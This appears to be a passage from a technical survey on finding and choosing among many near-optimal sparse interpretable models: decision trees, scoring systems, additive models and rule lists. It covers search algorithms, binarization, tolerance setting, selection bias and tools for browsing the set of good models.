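Babbar and colleagues developed a faster method, RESPLIT, that is not guaranteed to find every good tree. It uses SPLIT to find promising top parts of trees, then runs TreeFARMS on each group of cases at the bottom of those parts. This saves time because TreeFARMS only has to list shallow subtrees. For ten random resamples of the bike-rental data, RESPLIT took about three minutes in total, compared with about four hours for the full computation.

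They measured precision, the share of returned trees that belong to the Rashomon set. It was 27 out of 27 on COMPAS and 370 out of 380 on the bike data, but only 243 out of 460 on HIV data. Most of the trees that did not belong were very close to the limit.

A method can have high precision and still miss most of the set. For example, a method that returned only one tree, from a set of a million good ones, would have perfect precision. Recall, the share of the set that a method finds, matters more to someone who wants to choose among all the good trees.

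### PRAXIS

Heile and colleagues designed PRAXIS, published in June 2026, to reach high recall with much less computation. The exact methods are slow partly because their lower bounds are optimistic, so they can discard a split only if even an unrealistically good completion of the tree would exceed the limit. PRAXIS instead evaluates each split using the objective value of a real tree that a fast method has built.

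PRAXIS uses a fast method called a proxy, by default a modified LicketySPLIT. For each group of cases, PRAXIS tries every possible split and runs the proxy on both sides. If the two resulting objective values add up to more than the budget, which is the highest value still allowed, it discards the split. Otherwise it searches each side the same way, with a budget for that side.

The limit on each side's score depends on how low the other side's score can be. Suppose the limit for a split is 80, and the proxy scores are 40 on the left and 36 on the right.

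1. The total is 76, so PRAXIS keeps the split. It gives the left side a budget of 80 − 36 = 44.
2. The search on the left finds a subtree that costs 38, which is better than the proxy's 40. The right side therefore gets 80 − 38 = 42.
3. The search on the right finds a subtree that costs 33. The left side can now spend 80 − 33 = 47, so PRAXIS searches it again for subtrees that cost between 44 and 47.
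4. If the left side yields nothing cheaper than 38, the right side's budget stays the same and the search of this split ends.

Without the repeated searches, PRAXIS would miss every tree with a left subtree that costs between 44 and 47.

PRAXIS can easily guarantee perfect precision because it has the actual objective value of every tree it returns and can compare that value with the limit. This guarantee applies to a limit the user has fixed. If the limit is instead set at 3% above the best tree's objective value and PRAXIS has missed the best tree, the limit will be slightly too high.

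Recall has no such guarantee, because the proxy may do badly on a particular group. Suppose the budget is 80 and the best subtrees on the two sides have objective values of 39 each, but the proxy finds only subtrees with values of 41. The proxy total is 82, so PRAXIS discards the split, although the best tree that uses it has a value of 78. PRAXIS also misses every other good tree that uses the split at that point.

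Heile and colleagues prove that PRAXIS will find a given tree if, at every split, a certain total stays within the budget. The total is the sum of the proxy's values for the two groups the split creates and for all the groups that branched off on the way down to it. They also prove that if the proxy is exact for the whole data set but up to 5% too high for smaller groups, raising the budget by 5% guarantees that no tree is missed. However, to know how far off the proxy is, an analyst would have to solve the smaller groups exactly, which PRAXIS is meant to avoid.

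The running time is at most proportional to

|R| × n × k³ × d³

where |R| is the number of trees in the Rashomon set. The time per tree therefore grows at most eightfold when the number of features doubles. For TreeFARMS, SORTeD and RESPLIT, the time per tree can grow exponentially in the worst case.

The table shows some of the measured times, with λ = 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and a maximum depth of five. A dash means the method did not finish within 90 hours or needed more than 200 GB of memory.

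| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 43 min | 34.4 h | – |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | 37 h | – | – |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s | 39 min | 18 h | – |
| Magic | 19,020 | 80 | 31 s | 10 min | 4.5 min | – |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.1 s | 12 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 s | 32 s | 6 min | 12.5 s |
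| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – | – |

The speed ranking of the older methods varies by dataset. RESPLIT was slower than the exact method SORTeD on Magic, and TreeFARMS was much faster than SORTeD on Taxi. PRAXIS was the fastest on all seven datasets. It took 85 times as long on Madeline as on Churn, even though Madeline has fewer cases and features, probably because Madeline has far more good trees to list.

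Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS's results with a complete list of good trees on 22 data sets. Average recall over five random resamples was at least 0.98 on every data set, both with λ = 0.02 and with λ = 0.005, and it was often exactly 1. Recall on the hardest problems remains unknown, because a complete list is available only where an exact method can finish. For four very demanding cases, the researchers compared PRAXIS with RESPLIT instead. On Churn and Electricity, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than RESPLIT's best tree, even though RESPLIT had shown good precision in the earlier tests.

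PRAXIS can also find a single tree quickly. With a tolerance of 3%, its best tree had the same objective value as the proven optimum on every data set where both searches finished (up to 50 data sets). On a set of news articles with λ = 0.005, it took less than three minutes, while an exact solver needed more than 20 hours. PRAXIS does not prove that its best tree is optimal, so an analyst who needs a proof still has to run an exact solver.

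### Turning numbers into yes-or-no questions

All these methods need yes-or-no features, so an analyst has to turn numbers such as income and age into questions like "Is income below 30,000?" This step is called binarization. Using every possible cut-off could produce thousands of questions for one feature, so analysts usually keep only a few. Babbar and colleagues, for instance, note that some methods divide each feature into a few equal-sized groups.

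This choice can exclude good trees before the search begins. If trees can split income only at 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000, no method will find a tree that splits at 26,500, and the proof of optimality covers only trees that use those three cut-offs.

Some methods sort the cases by a feature such as income and never place a cut-off between two neighbours with the same outcome, for example two defaulters. This can rule out the most accurate tree, because a cut-off between two defaulters can be useful when a second feature then splits one of the sides. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set with two features on which the rule lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

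A popular alternative is to train a large ensemble of boosted trees and keep the cut-offs it relies on. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (*ArborEnum*, August 2026) consider this effective for finding one optimal tree but less suitable for a Rashomon set, whose purpose is to show the alternatives.

ArborEnum works with every cut-off directly. Moving a cut-off slightly affects few people, so ArborEnum can use one calculation to rule out a whole range of cut-offs. If eight applicants have incomes between two cut-offs, switching from one to the other sends only those eight down a different branch, so the lowest possible cost changes by at most eight. Suppose the limit is 75 and the best tree with a cut-off of 30,000 costs 85. If eight or fewer applicants separate another cut-off from 30,000, any tree using that cut-off must cost at least 77, so ArborEnum can skip it. If 12 applicants separate them,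 the best tree might cost as little as 73, so ArborEnum has to check that cut-off.

The rule is exact if the computer finds the true lowest cost each time. ArborEnum can also use a fast proxy, as PRAXIS does, but it may then miss some trees. The table gives average times when every cut-off is available, with the same leaf penalty, tolerance and depth as before. The limits here were 100 hours and 128 GB.

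| Data set | Possible cut-offs | ArborEnum, exact | ArborEnum, with a fast proxy | PRAXIS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 279 | 23 min | 8 s | 2 min | 24 h |
| Churn | 16,400 | 72 h | 9 s | – | – |
| Credit | 174,581 | – | 66 s | – | – |
| Helena | 1,540,012 | – | 3 min | – | – |

PRAXIS took 35 seconds on Churn with 472 questions, but could not finish with all 16,400 cut-offs. The version of ArborEnum in the fourth column had an average recall of at least 0.945 on each of 20 data sets, measured against the best method that finished. Its recall was lowest on the Pol data set with λ = 0.005. Raising the tolerance from 3% to 3.75% during that search recovered all the missing trees, and the whole run took five and a half minutes, compared with more than 27 hours for the exact version.

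To see how much a coarse set of questions misses, the researchers started with few or no cut-offs on eight data sets and added more in stages. The number of trees kept growing, but part of that growth must come from near-duplicates, since a tree that splits at 30,000 and one that splits at 30,050 treat almost everyone alike. It is more informative to count the features that appear in any good tree and the people who receive conflicting predictions from different good trees. Most of the features turned up early, but on some data sets new ones still appeared late in the run. The number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to settle. A coarse set of questions can therefore make a feature look irrelevant when some good trees use it, and make predictions look more certain than they are.

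An analyst can stop this staged search at any point and use the trees found so far. Running it to the end took a median of about 3% longer than using all the cut-offs from the start.

### Which trees count as good?

The list also depends on the leaf penalty, the maximum depth and the tolerance, all of which the analyst chooses.

Most of the running times above are for λ = 0.02, which is a heavy penalty. On the 5,000 cases in Churn, an extra leaf adds as much to the objective as 100 errors. The penalty favors small trees even more when one outcome is rare. Suppose 12% of a bank's customers accept an offer. A single leaf that predicts "no" for everyone has an objective of 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A tree with eight leaves has an objective of at least 0.16 even if it makes no errors, so a tolerance of 3% excludes it. Xin and colleagues show a real example in which the tree with the lowest objective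 was a single leaf. When they measured errors by balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, the best tree had six leaves.

A smaller penalty λ allows larger trees, but usually makes the search slower and the set bigger. It can also make approximations less reliable. With a fast proxy, ArborEnum's lowest average recall was 0.945 at λ = 0.005, while at λ = 0.02 it missed no trees on any data set.

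A depth limit of five allows up to 32 leaves, far more than most people would want in a readable tree. But it excludes some small trees that are long and narrow. For example, a rule list with seven rules has only eight leaves but needs a depth of seven. On the data sets that Heile and colleagues tested at that depth, PRAXIS took 11 seconds and SORTeD did not finish in 150 hours.

The tolerance is a percentage of the lowest objective value, so larger trees qualify less easily when that value is small. If the best tree's value is 0.30, a tolerance of 3% allows 0.009 more, and at λ = 0.02 a tree with one more leaf qualifies only if it lowers the error rate by at least 1.1 percentage points. If the best tree's value is 0.08, the required reduction is almost 1.8 points. Asking SORTeD for the best 10,000 trees avoids choosing a percentage, but the last of them may be almost as good as the first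 on one data set and much worse on another.

All these scores are calculated on the training cases. For 400 borrowers, an allowance of 0.009 amounts to fewer than four errors, and a different sample of 400 could easily change the differences between the trees' scores by that much. Some trees just outside the limit will therefore predict new cases as accurately as trees inside it.

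## How are sparse scoring systems, additive models and rule lists found?

Decision trees are clumsy at adding up small warning signs. Suppose a lender predicts default for anyone with at least three of five warning signs. A tree needs 20 leaves because it must keep a separate count along every path. A scoring system needs five items worth one point each and a cut-off of three. Each form of sparse model suits some patterns better than others, and each needs its own search method.

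### Scoring systems

Doctors often use scoring systems that experts wrote by hand. For example, a panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%.

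Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, choose both from data. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

average logistic loss + C × (number of non-zero coefficients)

where every coefficient is a whole number, for example from −5 to 5. The logistic loss on one case is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if the model gave that outcome 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. C is the most loss the analyst will accept to drop one item from the card.

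An analyst who wants a scoring system with at most five items can set that limit directly. The method then minimises the logistic loss using at most k non-zero coefficients (here, k = 5), all of which must be small whole numbers. The analyst can add other constraints in the same way, such as "use at most three age thresholds".

These conditions make the problem NP-hard, so it is tempting to use the lasso and round the result. The lasso minimises

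average loss + C × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

This is much easier to solve, but the penalty sets many coefficients to zero and also shrinks the rest. To get down to five items, the analyst may need a penalty so heavy that the remaining coefficients are far too small.

Rounding then adds a second error. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lasso model whose coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 are rounded to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first item was worth about 1.7 times as much as the second and is now worth the same, and the last three items no longer affect the score.

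RiskSLIM avoids both errors by searching the whole-number cards directly. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one point without crossing it lies on or below it everywhere. The algorithm collects these planes and uses the highest one at each point as an estimate of the loss that is never too high. It finds cards that do well under this estimate, calculates their true loss, and adds new planes there. The estimate gives a lower bound on the best possible objective, and the best card so far gives an upper bound. When the bounds meet, that card is provably optimal.

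The proof can take a long time. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, RiskSLIM took nine minutes to find a card within 10% of the optimum and almost four hours to find the best one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes for cards with more than two items on the COMPAS data, or more than one on the FICO data.

### How FasterRisk builds a pool of cards

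FasterRisk gives up the proof and usually finishes within minutes. It has three steps.

The first is a beam search for a good model with at most k features, whose coefficients need not be whole numbers yet. The search tries each feature on its own and keeps the ten best models. It then tries adding every other feature to each of those ten, keeps the ten best two-feature models, and continues until it reaches k features. Unlike a greedy search, it does not depend on a single first choice. It can still miss the best five-feature model if that model contains none of the four-feature models it kept.

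In the second step, the computer removes one feature from the best model, tries every possible replacement, and keeps the models whose loss is within a tolerance of the best. Liu and colleagues call the result a Rashomon set, but it is only part of the full set because it leaves out every model that differs from the best in two or more features. They also usually set a wide tolerance, 30% of the lowest loss. If the lowest loss is 0.50, the limit is 0.65, which is close to the 0.69 loss of a model that gives everyone a 50% risk.

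The third step turns each model in the pool into a card. The computer multiplies the coefficients by a number m before rounding and divides the total by m when it calculates the risk. With m = 3, the lasso coefficients above become 4.35, 2.61, 2.49, 1.41, 0.69 and 0.45, which round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. This keeps the proportions much better than rounding the original coefficients directly, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. FasterRisk typically tries 20 values of m, up to the one that brings the largest coefficient to 5, and keeps the card with the lowest loss.

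It also rounds one coefficient at a time, taking the earlier roundings into account. Suppose two warning signs always occur together and each has a coefficient of 1.4. Ordinary rounding gives 1 and 1, which is 0.8 too low for anyone with both signs. After rounding the first down to 1, the computer can round the second up to 2, so the total is only 0.2 too high. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much loss this rounding can add.

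### From points to a risk

One FasterRisk card estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in patients having a biopsy. The last column shows the scoring for a 65-year-old whose lesion is oval and has a sharply defined margin.

| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 0 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 0 |
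| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **−4** |

A table on the card converts −4 into a risk of 13.8%. The formula behind it is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total + w₀)/m))

where w₀ is a constant. The printed risks correspond to w₀ = −2 and m of about 3.28. For this patient, (−4 − 2)/3.28 is −1.83, and 1/(1 + e^1.83) is 13.8%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.36. If the margin were spiky, the total would be 3 and the risk 57.6%.

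Another card in the pool for the same data replaces the item for an oval shape with one point for an age of 45 or over. The same patient scores −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 on this card, which means a risk of 21.9%. The two cards have almost the same AUC on test cases, 0.853 and 0.859, but give this patient quite different risks.

### The ellipsoid of good additive models

A GAM whose curves consist of steps works like a scoring system with unrounded points. Each bin, such as "age 25 to 40", is a yes-or-no feature with its own coefficient. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, fit these coefficients by minimising

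logistic loss + λ₂ × (weighted sum of squared coefficients) + λₛ × (number of steps)

The second term keeps the curves from swinging too far, and the third makes the model sparse. The Rashomon set contains every GAM for which this total is at most a limit θ. The coefficients can take any value, so the set is infinite and nobody can list it, but its shape can be described.

The method starts by fixing the bins. The number of steps is then constant, and what remains is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the coefficients w. At its lowest point w* the slope is zero, so for small moves away from w* the change in loss comes almost entirely from the curvature:

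L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss rises as coefficients change, alone or together. With this approximation, the condition L(w) ≤ θ becomes

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*))

With two coefficients this is the inside of an ellipse, and with more it is an ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid is long in directions where the data contain little information. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.5 and the tolerance is 1%, so the loss can rise by 0.005. The curvature for one bin's coefficient is roughly the share of patients in the bin times the average of p(1 − p), where p is a patient's predicted risk. If the bin holds 20% of patients and that average is 0.2, the curvature is 0.04, and the coefficient can move by 0.5 in either direction if the other coefficients stay fixed. If the bin holds 0.2% of patients and the average is the same,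 the coefficient can move by 5.

Zhong and colleagues found a real case of this in intensive care data. One model's curve for PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, had a deep dip in a bin with only 0.012% of the data. When they sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, the curve jumped downwards at that point in 7,012 of them and upwards in some of the others. A doctor who saw only the first model could easily have mistaken the dip for a medical fact.

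The quadratic formula becomes less reliable far from w*, so the researchers use it only to get a starting ellipsoid. They adjust the ellipsoid's centre and shape to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. At equal volume, the adjusted ellipsoid had a larger share of its models in the true set than the starting ellipsoid or ellipsoids drawn around GAMs refitted to random subsets of the data. The volume of the true set is unknown, so the test does not show what share of the good GAMs the ellipsoid covers.

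To get sparser models, the method merges neighbouring bins by giving them the same coefficient. This cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is a smaller ellipsoid that takes only a few sums to calculate. The calculation takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 300 to 1,100 seconds for fitting an ellipsoid from scratch. The speed matters because a model with four features and 20 bins can be reduced to 12 bins in 12,870 ways. The slices become less accurate as the method merges more bins.

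### A user's constraint as a small optimization problem

Suppose a doctor thinks that the predicted risk should not rise between two neighbouring bins of blood pressure, but the best coefficients for those bins are 0.3 and 0.5. The computer looks for the acceptable model nearest the centre of the ellipsoid. If c is the centre and Q a table of numbers that describes the shape, the problem is to minimise

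(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c), subject to the doctor's constraint

If the answer is at most 1, the model is inside the ellipsoid. In the simplest case, the ellipsoid is a circle with radius 0.2 around the point (0.3, 0.5). The nearest point where the risk does not rise is (0.4, 0.4), which is 0.14 from the centre, so a good model of this kind exists.

The doctor might instead draw the curve they want, with both coefficients at 0.7. That point lies outside the circle, so the computer finds the nearest point inside, about (0.48, 0.59). Part of the rise therefore remains.

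On real diabetes data, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. In 0.04 seconds, the computer found a good model with a steadily falling curve. When the researchers specified curves without the jump, the nearest good models still had a small jump.

If the minimum is above 1, no model in the ellipsoid meets the constraint. A good GAM might still meet it if it uses different bins or lies in the part of the true Rashomon set that the ellipsoid misses.

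### Rule lists

Rule lists are discrete, like trees, so a computer can check them one by one and discard whole groups. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, which minimises the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each rule. The analyst first collects candidate conditions that apply to enough people, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". CORELS then builds lists from the top down.

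Much of the pruning is possible because later rules cannot change the predictions for people whom earlier rules have already classified. Suppose there are 1,000 people, a list's score is its number of errors plus ten for each rule, and the best (lowest) score so far is 330. If the first two rules of a new list classify 700 people and get 315 of them wrong, the list will score at least 315 + 20 = 335, whatever rules follow. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules.

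CORELS also saves work by comparing different orders of the same rules. If two lists start with the same three conditions in different orders, they leave the same people for the remaining rules, so CORELS needs to continue only from the better start. On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. On the COMPAS data, one such list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no reoffending for everyone else.

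Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, extended CORELS to find every good rule list. CORELS compares the lower bound with the best objective value found so far, but their method compares it with a fixed limit, the error of the best list plus ε. It cannot keep only the best order of the same rules, because the second-best order may also be good enough. The method searches one branch at a time and outputs each good list as it finds it, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of lists.

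On the COMPAS data, it found 23,354 lists in about 18 minutes, while an older method found 40 in 100 minutes. These lists have at most two rules and a fallback, and the 64 conditions the researchers used allow only about 32,800 such lists. Allowing one more rule would multiply that number by 128.

Most of the 23,354 lists are poor, because the tolerance was 15 percentage points. The best list was wrong in 34.8% of cases, and predicting "no" for everyone was wrong in 44.8%, so a tolerance of ten points is enough to include the list that predicts "no" for everyone. The number of lists roughly doubled from 5,679 at nine points to 11,446 at ten.

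### Rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no order. The set predicts "yes" for anyone who meets at least one rule and "no" for everyone else. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) again minimises the share of errors plus λ for each rule. Its lower bound counts only false alarms and the penalty, because adding a rule can correct a missed "yes" but cannot remove a false alarm.

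With 50 candidate rules, there are about 10¹⁵ possible rule sets. An exact search works well when the limit is strict, but a looser limit can leave too many good sets to list. Researchers developed a way to estimate the number of good sets in that case and draw a fair sample of them.

The method estimates the number of good rule sets by counting them in a small random portion of all sets. The computer picks about half of the candidate rules at random and keeps only the rule sets that contain, say, an even number of them. This removes about half of all sets, good and bad alike. After ten such conditions, about one set in 1,024 is left. If the exact search finds 37 good sets among these, the estimated total is 37 × 1,024, or about 38,000. The computer repeats this with new random conditions and takes the median estimate. It also samples good sets from small groups in a similar way, which gives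 each good set a nearly equal chance of selection.

A faster method builds rule sets in stages, keeping only a random selection at each stage. Its guarantee that all qualifying sets are nearly equally likely to appear holds only when that selection is very large. At practical sizes, some sets may be far more likely to appear than others. On a small credit problem with exactly 2,807 qualifying sets, the first method estimated 2,810 and the faster one 2,465.

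Sampling may be enough for many purposes. On the COMPAS data, samples of 400 rule sets gave nearly the same range of importance for each feature as the full collection of 2,003.

However, the limits in these experiments were often very loose. On COMPAS, Ciaperoni and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and tried limits on the total cost from 0.5 to 1.1. At 1.1, any single rule qualifies, even one that misclassifies everyone. In a collection they use as an illustration, accuracy ranges from 56% to 65%, while predicting "no" for everyone is about 55% accurate. The experiments are a good test of counting and sampling, but they give little evidence of how many accurate rule sets exist.

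### Falling trees

In a falling rule list, the predicted risk never rises from one rule to the next, so a doctor reading from the top sees the most urgent cases first. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) provides lower bounds for searching for such lists, but its search picks rules partly at random and returns one list without proving that it is the best.

*Falling Trees* extends the idea to trees. Wherever a split has a leaf on one side and further splits on the other, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf on the other side. The search method, GRAVITree, minimises

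errors / n + μ × (number of splits with further splits on both sides)

This penalty applies to the tree's shape, not its number of leaves. A large μ allows only rule lists, while a small μ also allows branching that prevents enough errors. To keep the trees small, the analyst also sets a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases per leaf.

The falling condition makes the search easier. Suppose the most recent leaf on a path has a risk of 40%, and a possible next split would create a group with a risk of 45%. No matter how the computer divides that group, at least one of its leaves will have a risk of 45% or more, so the computer can reject the split immediately.

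To save time, GRAVITree sometimes reuses a stored answer from a search with a slightly different limit on risk. The set of trees it finds may therefore differ slightly from the true set, but every tree it returns satisfies the falling condition.

Falling trees, which branch, usually made fewer errors than falling rule lists but needed more checks to reach a high-risk prediction. On census data about income, the trees had an average test error of 20.4%, compared with 29.0% for the lists. People with the higher income passed through an average of 3.4 checks in the trees and 2.4 in the lists.

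### What each search returns, and what each form cannot express

| Form | What the search returns | What the form handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | One provably best card (RiskSLIM), or a pool of similar ones (FasterRisk) | Features whose effect depends on other features |
| GAM | An ellipsoid for each choice of bins, from which users can sample | The same |
| Rule list | Every good list, if the lists are short | Many small effects that add up |
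| Rule set | Every good set under a strict limit, otherwise a sample and an estimated count | The same, and degrees of risk |
| Falling tree | Almost exactly the full set, within limits on depth and leaf size | Patterns in which low-risk cases are the easiest to separate first |

The number of possible scorecards is finite, so a computer could in principle list all the good ones. But five items chosen from 40 features, with points from −5 to 5, already give about 66 billion possible cards before the constant is chosen, and neither RiskSLIM nor FasterRisk tries to list every good one. For rule lists that check one feature at a time, Heile and colleagues prove that a slightly modified PRAXIS finds every good list up to the chosen depth. PRAXIS does not have this guarantee for trees in general.

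The main weakness of additive forms is that they miss effects that features have only in combination, such as those of job and purpose in the loan example from the previous section. A GAM fitted to these two features would give both a flat curve and everyone a 50% risk. A scoring system fitted to the logistic loss has the same problem. The analyst can solve it by adding a combined feature, "salaried and business loan", but has to know or guess that the combination matters.

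Rule-based forms have the opposite weakness. To predict default for anyone with at least three of five warning signs, a rule set needs ten rules, one for each group of three. A penalty on the number of rules would probably remove most of them, even though a scorecard can express the same pattern in five lines. A search limited to one form can therefore miss a model that is simple in another.

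## How should one model be chosen from the many?

A search for sparse models can return thousands, but a lender needs only one to decide on loans. Having to choose can be an advantage because, as Heile and colleagues point out, users can apply knowledge and preferences that are hard to write into a training objective. A careful choice has five steps.

1. Divide the past cases into three parts: one for fitting models, one for choosing between them and one for a final test. Set the tolerance before looking at any models.
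2. List the Rashomon set, or draw a sample if it is too large to list.
3. Remove models that are too big, and models that break a rule from the field, such as "more missed payments must never lower the predicted risk".
4. Compare the remaining models on matters that the training loss leaves out. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes causal reasoning, fairness and privacy.
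5. Test the chosen model once on the third part of the data.

### How large should the tolerance be?

One way to set the tolerance is to ask how many more wrong decisions the lender would accept to get a model that fits on one page. Statistical analysis can't determine that number, but it can help show which differences in accuracy are too small to detect.

The usual statistical method is the one-standard-error rule, which goes back to the 1984 book by Breiman and his co-authors. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) sets it out in steps. The analyst finds the model with the lowest estimated error, calculates the standard error of that estimate, and picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. For an error rate e measured on n cases,

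standard error = √(e(1 − e)/n)

If the most accurate tree has an error of 20% on 2,000 cases, one standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the analyst chooses the smallest tree with an error of at most 20.9%. With 200 cases, one standard error is 2.8 points, and the limit rises to 22.8%.

The rule ignores that all the trees are tested on the same cases, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the smaller tree has an error of 20.9% and gives a different prediction from the best tree for only 3% of people. The standard error of the difference between their error rates is then about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.9 points is probably real. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, makes the same criticism. The original rule chose models with far too few resonances (peaks in a measured curve), while a modified rule that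 allows for this correlation came close to the true number.

The one-standard-error rule is also only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it with a one-sided 5% significance test, which would allow about 1.6 standard errors, and finds no principle that favours either. In a simulation from *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule halved the size of the selected models and had about the same effect as fitting them to 23% of the data.

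A third method is to measure how accuracy on held-out cases changes as the tolerance grows. In an example from *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), the average accuracy of the models in the set rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. The average suits the paper's purpose, which is to let the whole set vote on which cases to label next, but it matters less to someone who will use only one model.

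A small change in the tolerance can greatly change the size of the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives an upper limit on that size when any combination of yes-or-no predictions is possible. For N people and a small tolerance ε, there are at most about e^(πN√(ε/3)) good combinations, under a simplifying assumption about how predictable the people are. For 100 people, doubling ε from 0.01 to 0.02 raises this limit from about 75 million to about 140 billion. Small trees can produce far fewer combinations, but it is still sensible to repeat the analysis with a second tolerance to see whether the choice changes.

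### Why the best of thousands looks better than it is

Suppose 1,000 trees each classify 70% of people in the population correctly, and an analyst tests them all on the same 500 people. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the trees' errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 76.6% on average. Good trees usually share many of their errors, which lowers the expected highest score. But even if each pair of trees disagreed about only 9% of people, the top-scoring tree would still score about 73% on average, although it would classify only 70% of new people correctly.

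*BRIDGE* (2026), on approving updates to models, explains why a model chosen for having the best validation score tends to have a score that is too high. A validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, but the winner's score is the highest of many noisy scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, finds that this bias is largest when samples are small and the candidates are nearly tied. Members of a Rashomon set are nearly tied by definition, at least on the training objective.

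More data reduces the bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that it builds up early and becomes negligible once one candidate has a clear lead. In the example, no tree can take a lasting lead, but 5,000 test cases would still shrink the winner's advantage from 3 points to about 1.

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) distinguishes between an inflated score and a bad choice of model. In the example, all the trees are equally good, so the analyst loses nothing by picking the lucky one, and only its reported accuracy is wrong. The choice is harmful if luck puts a worse tree ahead of a better one.

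The simplest remedy for selection bias is to test the chosen model on data that played no part in the choice. If data are too scarce for that, an analyst can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection on different parts of the data. This takes more computation, and it estimates the performance of the selection procedure, not of the chosen model. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and accounts for similarities among the candidates. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) describes an older correction that sometimes overestimates the error.

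The bias affects any measure the analyst uses for choosing. If the analyst picks the tree with the smallest gap in error rates between men and women, that tree's gap will probably be larger on new cases. A filter such as "no trees that use age" does not cause this bias if the analyst chooses it without looking at the validation results.

### Tools for browsing the set

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a program that draws a whole Rashomon set of decision trees as a disc made of rings. The innermost ring shows the conditions that trees check first, and each ring further out shows the next conditions. A segment is wider if more trees contain the path from the centre to that segment. Users can click on a segment to see only its trees, or filter the trees by accuracy, depth or features. They can also open several trees side by side and save favourites with a note of their reasons.

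The demonstration uses 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. More than half of them check prior crimes first, and all of them use that feature. A filter finds 33 trees that use neither age nor sex, and a fictional data scientist picks one. In a second fictional example, a developer at an insurance company narrows 911 trees to two that need only a car's passenger capacity and safety score. Wang and colleagues did not test the program with users.

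*VAR* (Iin, 2025) plots each model as a dot whose position and colour show three measures, such as training accuracy, test accuracy and number of leaves. On the FICO data, the plot showed that some trees did well in training but much worse on test cases. Five experts tried the program and liked it, but their most common complaint was that dots overlap. Iin collected their comments but did not measure whether they chose better models.

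*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 92 GAMs fitted to bike-rental data, each explaining at least 83% of the variation. The models differed in which features they used, how fine their curves were, how many pairs of features they combined, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The participants were 108 people with management experience. For 53 of them, software learned from their ratings which kinds of model they found helpful and picked a final model to match. The other 55 got a model at random.

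Many users gave consistent ratings to models that shared a property, and different users preferred different properties, which suggests that people have different needs. Rosenberger and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the fact that the 53 people ended up with 44 different models. That number alone is weak evidence, because handing out the 92 models at random would give about 40 different ones on average.

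The participants then used their final models to write down five insights for managing a bike-rental company. On a scale from 0 to 6, the insights averaged 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, but the difference was not significant. The task involved only five features, so a harder task might have given a different result.

### Equally accurate models disagree about individuals

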